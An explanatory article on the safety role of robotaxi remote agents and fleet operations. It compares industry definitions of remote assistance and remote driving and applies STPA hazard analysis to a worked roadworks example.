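# Remote assistance and fleet operations as part of a robotaxi's safety control

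## How a robotaxi service is run, and what a control structure is

A robotaxi is a taxi with no driver on board. Hardware and software called the automated driving system (ADS) drive it, and passengers book it through a phone app. In a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported that it had over 3,000 vehicles in six US cities and provided more than 400,000 paid trips a week (Waymo, 2026). Markey had asked several companies what role remote workers play in operating their vehicles.

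Staff in operations centres answer requests from the vehicles. Mechanics and cleaners get the cars ready at depots, crews drive out to recover cars that cannot move, and engineers change the software that the whole fleet runs. Any of these people can prevent harm on a given trip or help to cause it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a way of analysing safety that covers such people together with the machine and is centred on a map of who controls what.

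### One trip and the people behind it

Before a car leaves its depot in the late afternoon, staff charge it, clean it, check its equipment and calibrate its sensors. Safety engineer Phil Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* classes all of this as maintenance, along with remote diagnosis, in which a technician reads a malfunction warning over the data link and judges whether the car must stop work at once or can wait for its next depot visit. The car also runs a software version that the company's release team chose and tested, perhaps only days earlier.

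When a passenger asks for a ride, dispatch software picks a car and sends it a pickup point and a destination. People oversee the dispatching. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) gathers the tasks of a control centre from the research literature. It describes a fleet manager who follows the schedule, reroutes vehicles around disruptions, monitors battery charge and passes requests for help to someone who can deal with them. *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (Rudin, Lettie and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US research organisation MITRE, reports that an operations centre can also mark an avoidance area on the map, which cars should then keep out of.

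Halfway through the trip, a parked delivery van blocks the lane. The ADS stops behind it and requests remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere while the ADS continues to do the driving. A remote agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and suggests a path around the van. The ADS checks that path against what its sensors detect at that moment, and can follow it, discard it, or wait. Waymo says such an exchange takes seconds, after which the agent returns to a pool to await a request from another car. It also says that in the vast majority of cases the ADS resolves the matter before an agent answers. Companies have different titles for their remote agents. Zoox calls them "TeleGuidance tacticians", Tesla "remote assistance operators", and the driverless-truck company Aurora "remote assistance specialists".

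Meanwhile, the passenger wonders why the car has stopped and presses the help button, and rider support answers. Some companies have a separate team for this, but at Tesla the remote agents talk to riders themselves over a two-way audio link.

Suppose the van driver now opens a door into the side of the car. At Waymo, the event response team would step in. Its members are the company's senior remote agents, all based in the United States, who respond to collisions, deal with the police and the rider, collect data for the reports that regulators require, and arrange towing. If the car could not continue, a field crew would travel to it and either drive it manually or take it away. On an ordinary trip, the passenger gets out and shuts the door. If the passenger leaves it open, Koopman notes, an operations team may call on a gig worker to close it. The dispatch software then sends the car to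 its next pickup or back to the depot.

Regulators had decided before the trip whether the company could run it and on what conditions, but they took no part in those twenty minutes. In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) oversees vehicle safety and collects crash reports, and state agencies such as California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issue permits. Zoox operates under an NHTSA exemption that expressly permits remote assistance and sets training and reporting requirements for it.

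Job titles are a poor guide to what these people do for safety. Koopman sorts the work by role into operating the equipment, supervising it, deciding, responding to incidents, standing by, and maintaining. Each role has an on-site and a remote version, and one person may fill several. For remote agents, the most important distinction is between supervising and deciding. A supervisor has to notice trouble unprompted and intervene, whereas a decider waits for the automation to send a request. Waymo describes its agents in the second way, as people who answer requests and do not watch over a car or a group of cars. Wolf and colleagues also separate the fleet manager from the person who helps a single vehicle, citing an argument by Dix and co-workers that nobody can do both jobs at once because each requires its own full picture of the situation.

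### What the automation takes on

Engineers call the real-time work of driving the "dynamic driving task". It covers steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road, but not choosing a destination or scheduling a trip. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 according to how much of this task the machine performs and who has to step in when the machine can't continue.

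At Level 4, the level of a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, the ADS performs the entire dynamic driving task within limits that its developer sets. These limits, called the operational design domain, may be a set of streets, a range of speeds or certain kinds of weather. The ADS must also cope by itself when the car reaches those limits or a part breaks, so nobody, in the car or elsewhere, has to be ready to take over the driving.

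A vehicle that has to cope by itself usually stops. The aim is to reach a minimal risk condition, which Wolf and colleagues define as a stable, stationary state that minimises the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre that gets the vehicle there is called a minimal risk manoeuvre, and Zoox gives an automated pullover as an example. Waymo designs its cars to find a safe place to pull over when they lose their connection to the remote agents, and Aurora's trucks are meant to leave the freeway safely if no agent responds. Whether a stop meets the definition depends partly on where the vehicle stops, because stopping in a fast lane carries a different risk from stopping on the shoulder. Wolf and colleagues assume in their framework that the vehicle always reaches a suitable stopping place safely.

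A Level 4 label defines how the machine and a human driver divide the driving. Koopman points out that it doesn't cover how many people advise the car, rescue it or stand by to help.

### An accident in which no part failed

In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander during its descent to Mars. The lander's software had to shut off the engines that slowed its descent as soon as it touched the ground, which very sensitive sensors in the landing legs detected. When the legs unfolded, high above the surface, the sensors produced brief false signals. Such noise was normal and expected, but the software requirements did not account for it. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) suggests that the requirements may have omitted it because this part of the software was not supposed to be running yet. The programmers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. The software treated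 the noise as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

The lander's legs unfolded as they should, and its software did what the specification required. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012) calls this type of loss a component interaction accident, as distinct from a component failure accident, in which a part stops performing its intended function. By this definition, a part fails only when it doesn't meet a requirement. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Reliability and safety are therefore separate properties, and sturdier legs or a more dependable processor would not have saved the lander.

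Most older methods of hazard analysis are designed to find failures. An analyst divides the system into parts, estimates how often each part fails and combines the figures, or traces a chain of events: moisture enters a tank, the metal corrodes and weakens, and the tank bursts under pressure. Leveson and Thomas grant that this worked well enough for older electromechanical machinery. But the calculation is valid only if failures occur at random with a probability that can be estimated. Software and people don't behave like that, and no failure rate can be assigned to a requirement that somebody forgot to write down.

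### Safety as control

Leveson's alternative is STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, accidents result from inadequate control of a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one possible cause of inadequate control.

An analyst begins by identifying losses, which are outcomes the people concerned refuse to accept, such as a death, damage to property or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst surrounding conditions. A safety constraint is a requirement that the system avoid that state. If the hazard is that a lander reaches the surface too fast, the constraint is that it must not exceed a certain speed on landing.

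The controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, enforces the constraint. It issues control actions to the thing it controls and receives feedback about the result. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its representation of that thing's state. This model is a set of stored values in a program and a mental picture in a person, who uses procedures, training and habit to decide how to act on it. In the lander, the software was the controller, the engine shutdown was the control action, and the leg signal was the feedback. The signal set the process model to "landed" while the craft was still in the air, so the software followed its rules correctly and shut down the engine.

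People make the same kind of mistake when their feedback is poor. Leveson and Thomas describe a case from the University of Graz in which the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a halt, but the simulator's software did not reproduce the dip, so pilots kept braking longer and harder than they needed to. The remedy was to give pilots that feedback rather than to blame them or buy stronger pedals.

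Real systems have many controllers, and a control structure is a map of them that shows the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. Controllers with more authority are placed higher on the map. In aviation, air traffic control is above the flight crew, the crew is above the aircraft's automation, and the automation is above the physical aircraft, so the crew and the automation each control the level below and are controlled from above. Commands go down the map and feedback goes up. Information can also pass sideways between controllers that have no authority over one another.

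The handbook warns that a line of control on such a map does not imply obedience. Pilots may disregard an instruction from air traffic control when the safety of the flight demands it, but the instruction is still a control action. The handbook also warns that being able to provoke a response is not the same as having control. A pilot who declares an emergency makes the controllers on the ground react, but the declaration is feedback because the pilot has no authority over them. Control in this sense involves purposeful decisions towards a goal, and usually some supervision of the levels below. It can be quite indirect, and Leveson and Thomas include company procedures, government regulation, insurance and even workplace culture.

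Analysts use such a map in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe control actions, which are those that lead to a hazard in a given context. They also look for reasons why a controller might take those actions.

### The control structure of a robotaxi service

The physical car in traffic is at the bottom of the map. In *Using STAMP for the Modeling and Control of Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, a presentation to an MIT workshop, Pimentel and Guska (2026) distinguish the vehicles in the operator's own fleet, which it can control, from traffic lights, pedestrians and other people's cars, which it can only monitor.

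The ADS is directly above the car in the control structure. It commands the steering, brakes and motor, and gets feedback from cameras and other sensors, including sensors that monitor the car itself. Its process model includes the position and probable movement of everything nearby, the layout of the road, and the condition of the vehicle.

The next layer consists of remote agents, who deal with one vehicle at a time. What they can send it depends on the company. Waymo's agents check whether a cabin is empty or clean, supply information about a scene, and suggest paths. Agents at May Mobility, another operator of driverless vehicles, suggest or approve driving choices that the vehicle has proposed. Tesla's agents can also nudge a car a short way forwards or backwards at low speed, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems and change its destination. The agents receive video, vehicle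 data and maps, along with the request for assistance. Companies and their critics disagree about whether such advice counts as control, but a map of the control structure needs a line between agent and vehicle either way, because the map records what information can pass and in which direction.

Waymo's event response team has a wider role. Its members can speak to police officers and riders and call a tow truck, and they work from photographs of the scene, police reports and sensor logs. Rider support staff cannot control any part of the car, but they can tell passengers what to do and hear things from them that the sensors may have missed. A field crew takes instructions from the operations centre and can see the scene directly. Once a crew member takes the wheel, the crew bypasses the ADS. Leveson and Thomas allow for such bypasses in a control structure; pilots who brake by hand in an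 emergency also bypass the automation below them in that structure.

Depot staff act on the same car at another time of day. They can repair it, recalibrate it, keep it out of service or release it, based on their own inspection, diagnostic data and faults that others have reported. Waymo lists mechanics, electricians and service specialists among its depot jobs, but does not explain in its letter who releases a car for service or on what evidence.

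Fleet control sits above the people who handle single cars. Dispatch software assigns trips and sends cars to charge, while fleet managers reroute vehicles and set avoidance areas. Their feedback is a stream of positions, battery levels, delays and error messages, which gives a good picture of the fleet but little information about the street in front of any one car. They can also change how many cars are on the road. Zoox, for example, monitors how busy its remote agents are and will reduce the availability of its robotaxis, bring in more agents or move sessions to another centre if the load gets too high.

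The company's engineers and managers influence the cars less directly than agents do, and over a longer timescale. With each release, the software team changes the rules every ADS in the fleet uses to choose its actions. Managers write the procedures, set the training and decide how many agents are on shift. Both groups learn what happened from logs, recordings and reviews. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and Aurora records each remote assistance session from the moment the agent opens the tool. The software team may need days or weeks of driving to see what an update has done, whereas an agent finds out within seconds whether a car has moved.

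Regulators are in the top layer. They can grant, restrict or withdraw permission to operate, attach conditions, and require a recall. They learn about daily operation almost entirely from reports the companies compile, apart from complaints and their own investigations. Pimentel and Guska also place city governments and the general public in this layer.

Police officers, firefighters and other drivers are not on any company's chart of authority, but they exchange information with several layers at once. Wolf and colleagues list them, along with passengers and field crews, among the people a control centre must be able to have two-way communication with.

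Drawing the map can expose weaknesses before any detailed analysis begins. Leveson and Thomas name some common ones. A controller may be able to give a command but lack the feedback to choose it well. Feedback may reach someone who cannot act on it. For example, a rider might tell support that a door is not latching properly when only the depot can take the car out of service. Two controllers may also send one vehicle conflicting commands and have no way to notice. Dispatch software could, for instance, assign a new passenger to a car while a technician is arranging its return for repair.

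### Why a test of the vehicle is not enough

A car ferry in Washington State once arrived in port with rental cars that could not be driven off. The rental company had fitted an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferry's movement had triggered it. Leveson and Thomas report that the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferry both worked as designed, and no road test of one of those cars would have revealed the problem.

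According to Leveson and Thomas, testing parts separately gives a true picture of the whole only if the parts operate independently and each behaves the same alone as it does in place. There must also be no feedback loops among the parts, and examining their interactions two at a time must be enough.

A robotaxi service breaks these assumptions every day. The remote agent's answer changes what the car does next, which changes its next request. Cars share a pool of agents, so one car's wait depends on how many others have sent requests. The ADS relies on sensors that depot staff calibrated that morning to reject a bad suggestion. A software release can change which requests cars send and how they treat the answers.

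A trial of the vehicle alone can establish a great deal, such as how well the ADS detects cyclists or how hard it brakes, but it holds the rest of the control structure constant, usually in good working order. Pimentel and Guska's analysis includes an unsafe control action in which a remote agent reports a green light when the light is red, which cannot occur in a trial without a remote agent. Waymo and Zoox design their vehicles to refuse advice that conflicts with what the sensors detect, and Waymo checks this behaviour in every software release cycle. Testers would need the agent, the screen, the data link and the car working together under a realistic load to find out how often an unsafe answer would arrive in service and how often the car would catch it.

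Safety also depends on things that no instrument on the car measures. Pimentel and Guska include blocking an emergency responder among the losses to prevent, along with crashes and injured pedestrians. A robotaxi that has pulled over and stopped may meet every onboard criterion for its minimal risk condition and still be blocking an ambulance.

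## Does a person who only gives advice control the vehicle?

Companies that operate driverless vehicles say their remote agents give advice but do not control the vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), which the company posted on the day it wrote to Senator Markey, states this position in its title. Koopman replies that these agents make driving decisions, and that calling the decisions advice lets everyone avoid responsibility for them. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about terms, which the industry has defined in writing.

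### Assistance, driving and monitoring

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the levels of automation, also defines two kinds of remote help. In one, remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle whose ADS has met a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. *J3016* calls this provision "event-driven", meaning that the person responds to an event rather than keeping watch for one. The advice may include a new goal or task for the vehicle, but the ADS performs the complete dynamic driving task throughout. Choosing a destination or a departure time is dispatching, even when the same person does both jobs.

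In remote driving, a person who is not at the vehicle's own controls performs part or all of the dynamic driving task in real time. A remote driver does or completes the work of watching the road and has the authority to overrule the ADS on how the vehicle moves. Remote driving does not require a steering wheel. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver gets out of a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver lets go of the button and the car stops. The person is a remote driver, even though the car does the steering, because they are watching for hazards such as the dog.

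Whether remote help is labelled driving or assistance affects the level of automation a company can claim. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) places a vehicle at Level 3 if it relies on someone to drive it past an obstacle remotely, and at Level 4 if it receives instructions and makes the manoeuvre by itself. A robotaxi company therefore has a commercial reason, besides any safety reason, to limit its agents to assistance.

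J3016 has no separate entry for remote monitoring. It defines monitoring as the real-time sensing and processing of data, by a person or a machine, to operate a vehicle or support its operation. Being ready to answer a call is different from monitoring, since a person who hears a telephone ring has not necessarily been monitoring it. Under this definition, remote monitoring is watching a vehicle's data from elsewhere as they come in, whether or not the vehicle has sent a request.

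The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of developers that works under SAE's industry arm, describes remote assistance in its best practice as guidance, suggestions or recommendations without direct control of the vehicle (AVSC, 2023). Requests for assistance are prompted by "triggers", which are conditions that the ADS is not designed to handle. The best practice lists remote monitoring, remote driving, remote assistance and dispatching as separate functions. The international standard for low-speed automated vehicles on fixed routes also separates monitoring, assistance and driving (ISO, 2025).

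Definitions of remote driving differ. The British standards body BSI (2023) includes monitoring a vehicle with a view to a safety-critical intervention. Under that definition, a person who watches a car in order to stop it in an emergency is a remote driver even on a shift when nothing goes wrong. Companies use the terms more loosely. Waymo says its agents do not monitor vehicles. Zoox writes that its tacticians monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a request arrives, and it does not explain what a tactician should do on seeing danger before then. Nuro, another driverless-technology developer, refers to remote assistants who "supervise" its vehicles, a word that J3016 reserves for human drivers using Level 1 or 2 features.

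### The industry's argument

The argument that remote assistance is not safety-critical has three premises: the ADS performs the whole driving task, it can reject any advice it receives, and a person who does not drive is not responsible for driving safely. Aurora, which led the consortium's work on the definitions, summarises the best practice this way. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* adds that nobody expects remote assistants to notice something dangerous and intervene.

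In their letters to Markey, the companies cite design features to support this. Aurora built its trucks so that neither staff nor an intruder can operate the steering, brakes or accelerator remotely. Motional, a robotaxi developer with a remote centre in Las Vegas, writes that its ADS cannot cede driving authority to a remote operator.

To show that its car can reject advice, Waymo cites a video in which an agent suggests a route and the car waits because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that path. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent suggests merging again, and the car does so. Motional's ADS reassesses the scene at the moment of moving and will not proceed if it detects an object in the way, whatever the agent suggested. Zoox argues that even if a tactician is looking at delayed video, the robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicts with what is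 really there.

The companies also claim that a vehicle left without an answer stays safe. Aurora has a safety requirement that a specialist's failure to respond, for any reason, should not make a truck less safe. Motional's vehicles typically stop, or slow to a crawl, before they request help. If an agent cannot resolve the problem, the vehicle remains in its minimal risk condition and the company may send someone to it. Waymo adds that its cars sometimes request help as an extra check, even when they could confidently proceed.

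If all of this holds, a slow or absent remote agent only delays the passenger. That would be a large advantage over remote driving, where a frozen video feed leaves a moving vehicle without a driver.

### Does the ADS perform the whole task?

Under J3016, the dynamic driving task includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, and planning manoeuvres. Yet in one of SAE International's own examples of remote assistance, the assistant classifies an object. A car stops because an object in its lane seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the car to proceed.

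Koopman raises this objection, arguing that identifying an object or the colour of a traffic light is part of the dynamic driving task, even if only a small part. The same problem appears in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal to a United Nations working group on vehicle regulation. It covers cases in which the ADS needs support for tactical functions while it continues to perform the entire dynamic driving task, although J3016 counts tactical functions as part of that task.

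Defenders of the definitions can point to the term "real-time". The car has already stopped for the bag, the assistant has no deadline, and the ADS continues to monitor for anything else that might enter the lane. Defenders could also treat the assistant as one more source of information, because SAE International excludes from remote driving anyone who merely creates conditions that the ADS senses or receives, such as a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign.

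The standard makes it true by definition that the ADS performs the whole task, because it counts whatever the person contributes as an input to the task. We can't use this definition to determine how much of a particular decision came from the person.

### Can the vehicle check the answer?

A vehicle can use its sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is less able to check an answer about what something means. If the ADS requests help because it cannot tell what colour a light is, it has little to compare the answer with.

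Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a January 2024 case in which a Waymo robotaxi ran a red light on an incorrect command from a remote agent. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car, and there were no reports of injuries. The car could have refused the command but did not. A remote agent's mistake also contributed to a robotaxi passing a stopped school bus in Austin, according to a preliminary report by federal crash investigators cited in Koopman's *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*

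The ADS's power to refuse advice is weakest where the vehicle most needs help, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that agents are right 99 times in 100. If the ADS considers red and green equally likely and the agent answers "green", the chance that the light is green rises to 99%. Going ahead is then reasonable, but one such answer in a hundred sends the car through a red light. If the ADS had already put the chance of red at 99.9%, the same answer should raise its estimate of green only to about 9%, and it should refuse. But with so little uncertainty, it had little reason to request help. In the uncertain case, the ADS can still brake for a moped that it detects crossing, which is valuable but does not correct the agent's wrong answer about the light.

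Koopman argues that if the answer changes what the vehicle does, the person who gave it contributed to the result, and if it changes nothing, the request was a waste of time. Waymo's point about extra checks partly answers this, because an agent has no effect if the car resolves the matter before the answer arrives. But it doesn't cover requests that the car leaves open until someone replies. Markey asked what proportion of sessions end in human input that alters the driving plan, and Waymo declined to give the figure, saying it is a trade secret.

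### Safe without an answer, and safe with a wrong one

Aurora's requirement covers the case where nobody replies. A truck that pulls off the freeway when it gets no reply may still act on a mistaken one. In STPA, a controller can create a hazard by either giving or withholding an action, so even if the companies' claim is entirely correct, it covers only part of what an analyst has to examine.

Stopping is also not always a safe default. J3016 allows a vehicle to reach its minimal risk condition by stopping in its current travel path, which may be a fast lane. Waymo and Tesla have both built tools for remotely moving a stopped car out of a bad position, which suggests that neither company thinks a stopped car can always wait for a crew.

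### A driver in law and a controller in STPA

SAE International cautions that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have legal meanings that differ from its technical ones. When a legislature names the driver, it is usually deciding who is legally responsible for an offence or a crash. Koopman notes that Oklahoma law holds the ADS responsible for traffic violations, such as running a red light. Another state could name the company or the remote agent instead, without any change to how the vehicle works.

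In STPA, a controller does not have to be a driver. The police officer with the loudspeaker controls traffic but is not a driver under J3016. An instruction can also be a control action even if the recipient may reject it, as with air traffic control instructions that pilots may disregard. Waymo can therefore be right that its agents do not drive, while an analyst is also right to model the agent as a controller of the car.

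European rules combine the two positions. The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport systems* (2024) describes a national decree under which a remote operator may instruct the vehicle to perform, change or interrupt a manoeuvre, or acknowledge one it proposes. The ADS carries out the driving task at all times, as the American companies say theirs does. French law still requires the operator to have authorisation and a driving licence for that category of vehicle. The ministry also wants the safety demonstration to cover remote intervention wherever the system relies on it to operate safely. The European Union's regulation on fully automated vehicles bars the remote operator from driving, but also requires approval authorities to assess what happens when that operator makes a mistake, misunderstands or is absent.

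The companies' staffing rules also suggest that remote agents carry a safety burden. Waymo screens its agents for colour blindness, gives them random drug and alcohol tests, and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. An independent audit in 2025 compared its programme with the AVSC best practice. Colour vision matters mostly to someone who has to tell a red light from a green one, which suggests a safety purpose, although a company might take such precautions merely to provide a smooth service. The claim that only a driver carries a safety burden is the weakest of the three premises.

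### Koopman's case and his six roles

Koopman was less critical of the best practice when it was published. He told AutoVision News that it was useful and timely, and that frequent calls for help were an economic concern rather than a safety one. The danger he saw then was that a vehicle might not call for help because it had failed to detect that it needed it.

Koopman's later objection is mainly about accountability. If a remote agent's answer causes a crash, the company can say that the computer was responsible for safety, but a computer is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. He expects competition to make this worse, because a company that regards the work as harmless advice has little reason to pay for skilled people or good equipment. He would prefer to hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, including when it accepts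 bad advice. He recommends against holding individual agents responsible, since they could be blamed for faults in a system they did not design.

He has not always drawn the line in the same place. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, suggests that all remote assistance involving vehicle motion should probably be called driving. In his essay on human roles, he calls "driver" versus "non-driver" the wrong question and gives each of his six roles its own duties:

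| Role | What the person does | What safety requires of that person |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering | The duties of an ordinary driver |
| Supervisor | Watches the automation as it works | Noticing trouble and intervening unprompted |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a specific plan | Due care in that decision |
| Responder | Handles an open-ended problem, such as a stuck or crashed car | Reasonable decisions, made in time |
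| Standby | Waits to take up another role | Enough alertness to respond within the time allowed |
| Maintainer | Checks, repairs, calibrates and diagnoses | Correct procedures, and no continued use with a dangerous fault |

An agent's role can change during a single call. The agent is a decider when the vehicle requests permission to drive over a particular object. Once the automation has no plan left and the agent has to supply one, Koopman classes the agent as a responder.

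The companies reasonably object that calling all of this driving hides differences that matter to safety, the clearest being the effect of delay. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 250 milliseconds between its cars and agents abroad. A remote driver with that connection would see the road a quarter of a second late, and each command would take about another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 30 mph, a car travels nearly 7 metres in that half-second, before the driver's reaction time is counted. The same delay barely affects an agent who suggests a path to a stationary car, provided that the car checks the path again before it moves. Waymo says remote driving's sensitivity to delay is one reason it has never used it.

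This reply weakens the case for the six roles less than the case for the single word "driver". With the six roles, a regulator can set different requirements for different jobs, demanding a fast connection for operators and supervisors, and good pictures and enough time for deciders.

### Four borderline designs

Motional's vehicles can stop, describe the situation and propose a plan, which an agent approves or replaces. Darcyne Foldenauer, the AVSC's director, gives the example of temporary lane markings that lead onto a shoulder where the vehicle is not normally allowed to drive. The ADS requests confirmation before it follows them. By SAE International's definition this is remote assistance, because the ADS carries out the manoeuvre and watches the road. In a control structure, the agent's approval is still a control action, because the vehicle moves only if the agent agrees and the vehicle's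 own checks pass. If the agent doesn't respond, the vehicle stays where it is. If the agent approves by mistake, the vehicle's checks are the only remaining barrier.

May Mobility's agents can suggest or approve choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". The ADS must validate each suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it, and the agents have no access to steering or brakes. This is still remote assistance under J3016, but it gives the agents substantial authority because they can lift, in a particular case, a limit the company has set on what the vehicle does alone. How much protection the vehicle's own validation adds depends on how well it works outside the usual range, which May Mobility does not describe in its letter.

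**Waymo's 2 mph tool.** Waymo has developed a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road. A specially trained member of the event response team could prompt the car to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. The company does not regard it as remote driving, and the word "prompt" implies that the ADS still executes the movement. By the test in the key-fob example, the agent is only giving an instruction if the ADS watches for people and stops for them by itself. An agent who has to watch and halt the car is doing part of the driving task and is therefore a remote driver, even at less than walking pace. Waymo does not specify in its letter whether the ADS or the agent does this.

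**Tesla's direct control.** Tesla's remote agents can take over the driving. Tesla says they do this only after every other intervention has failed, so that a car in a bad position doesn't have to wait for a first responder or a field crew. An agent can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the software then limits the car to 10 mph. Tesla's other conditions include starting from a standstill and checking the connection and the vehicle's health. This is remote driving under any of the definitions above. The vehicle can still be classed as Level 4, since J3016 gives the example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that parks itself after a failure and then returns to its yard under a remote driver.

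At 10 mph, a car would travel a little over 2 metres during a half-second delay, enough to matter near a pedestrian or a barrier. Markey asked for average and worst-case delays, but Tesla's letter does not give them. He also asked each company to describe any crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part, and Tesla did not answer that question either. Its letter is therefore no evidence either way on whether its cars have crashed under remote control.

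Only Motional answered the crash question with a plain denial. Zoox referred Markey to its public crash reports, and Waymo treated the information as confidential. Aurora replied that its specialists only give advice, and May Mobility said that its agents cannot override the vehicle. Neither reply rules out a crash that resulted from wrong advice, because the agent in the red-light case was also only giving advice.

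## A worked hazard analysis of one request for help

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. The analyst chooses the losses and hazards to study, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions in it, and works out how each could come about. The case below and its numbers are invented.

A robotaxi with one passenger comes to roadworks on a two-way street. The crew has dug up 60 metres of the robotaxi's lane, so traffic from both directions takes turns in the other lane, and a worker at the near end directs it with hand signals. The robotaxi stops ten metres before the first cone. The worker raises an arm and moves it. The ADS detects a person directing traffic, but it cannot determine whether the gesture means "come" or "wait", or whether it is meant for the robotaxi. It plans a path through the open lane at 10 mph, which would take about 13 seconds. It then sends a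 remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, which the agent can confirm or refuse. The ADS does all the driving and keeps checking for obstacles, so this is remote assistance under SAE International's definition.

### Losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas suggest listing everyone with a stake in the system and turning what they value into losses. The passenger, the road crew and the drivers coming the other way want to stay unhurt. The company and the contractor want their equipment intact. An ambulance crew further back in the queue wants to get through. This gives three losses:

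- **L1:** death or injury
- **L2:** damage to vehicles or other property
- **L3:** delay to an emergency service

A hazard has to be a state of the whole system that its designers can influence and never want to occur. "The robotaxi is in the oncoming lane" doesn't qualify, because the car has to use that lane to get past. "The agent misreads the gesture" is a possible cause, which belongs in the fourth step. Leveson and Thomas also advise against the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since "the robotaxi drives unsafely" gives the analyst nothing to check. Three hazards fit the case:

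- **H1:** the robotaxi is too close to a person, vehicle or object (L1, L2)
- **H2:** the robotaxi is in the single open lane when opposing traffic has the right to use it (L1, L2, L3)
- **H3:** the robotaxi blocks the road for longer than the roadworks require (L3)

H3 covers a car that is already stationary, but how a car stops also matters. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) reports simulations that tested how a remotely driven car should respond when it loses its connection, using hundreds of scenarios based on real traffic scenes. Any immediate hard braking to a standstill led to high collision rates in urban settings. The simulated cars were moving when they lost their connection, so the result applies to the robotaxi only once it has set off.

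Inverting H2 gives a safety constraint: the robotaxi must not be in the open lane when opposing traffic has the right to use it. If it is there anyway, another kind of constraint requires someone or something to detect this and clear the lane. Neither constraint specifies a device or procedure, because choosing a solution this early could rule out a better one.

### The control structure

The map must include the worker as well as the car, the ADS and the remote agent. The worker is outside the company's authority but controls the traffic in both directions. The worker's gestures reach both the ADS and the agent through the car's cameras. In this invented system, the worker and the agent can't talk to each other.

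Leveson and Thomas start from a controller's responsibilities and work out what feedback it needs to meet them. The agent must decide whether the worker has released the robotaxi's lane, so the agent's process model must include whom the worker is signalling to, what the latest signal was, and whether opposing traffic has stopped. This requires video that starts before the request, a view of both the worker and the far end of the lane, and an indication of how old the images are. If the design provides only a still image of the worker, it lacks feedback the agent needs, even if the agent makes no mistake.

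The map also shows that both controllers depend on the same cameras. The agent is supposed to settle something that the ADS could not, using images the ADS already had. The agent may well be better than the ADS at interpreting a gesture. But if a parked digger hides the far end of the lane from the cameras, neither can see what is coming.

### The agent's answer

In the third step, the analyst writes each unsafe control action in five parts: who acts, the type of error, the action, the context, and the hazard it leads to. The context is essential because confirming is usually right at roadworks. If an action were dangerous in every context, engineers would leave it out of the design.

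The table applies the four types to the agent's action "confirm that it is safe to proceed". It gives one constraint and one causal scenario for each type, although a full analysis would have many more.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint | Causal scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent does not confirm while the worker is waving the robotaxi through and an ambulance is waiting behind it (H3) | A request from a car that is blocking a lane must get an answer within a set time or pass to someone who can clear the lane | The request looks routine on the agent's screen because it contains no information about the queue behind the car. The agent helps another car first |
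| Given when unsafe | The agent confirms while the worker is holding the robotaxi and releasing opposing traffic (H1, H2) | The agent must not confirm until the worker has released the robotaxi's lane and opposing traffic has stopped | The worker beckons to a truck driver at the far end. From the camera's angle, the gesture seems to be for the robotaxi |
| Too early or too late | The agent confirms after the worker has changed the signal from "come" to "wait" (H1, H2) | The ADS must discard a confirmation if the worker's signal has changed since the agent judged it | The agent interprets the signal correctly, then spends eight seconds checking the planned path. Meanwhile, the worker changes the signal |
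| Applied too long | The agent leaves the permission in force after the worker has closed the lane again (H1, H2) | A permission must expire if the car has not moved off within a set time | A pedestrian crosses just after the agent confirms. The ADS waits, then sets off 20 seconds later on the old permission |

The ADS could apply the constraint on late answers even though it couldn't understand the worker's signal. It would only need to detect that the worker's arm or position had changed, then discard the answer and send a new request.

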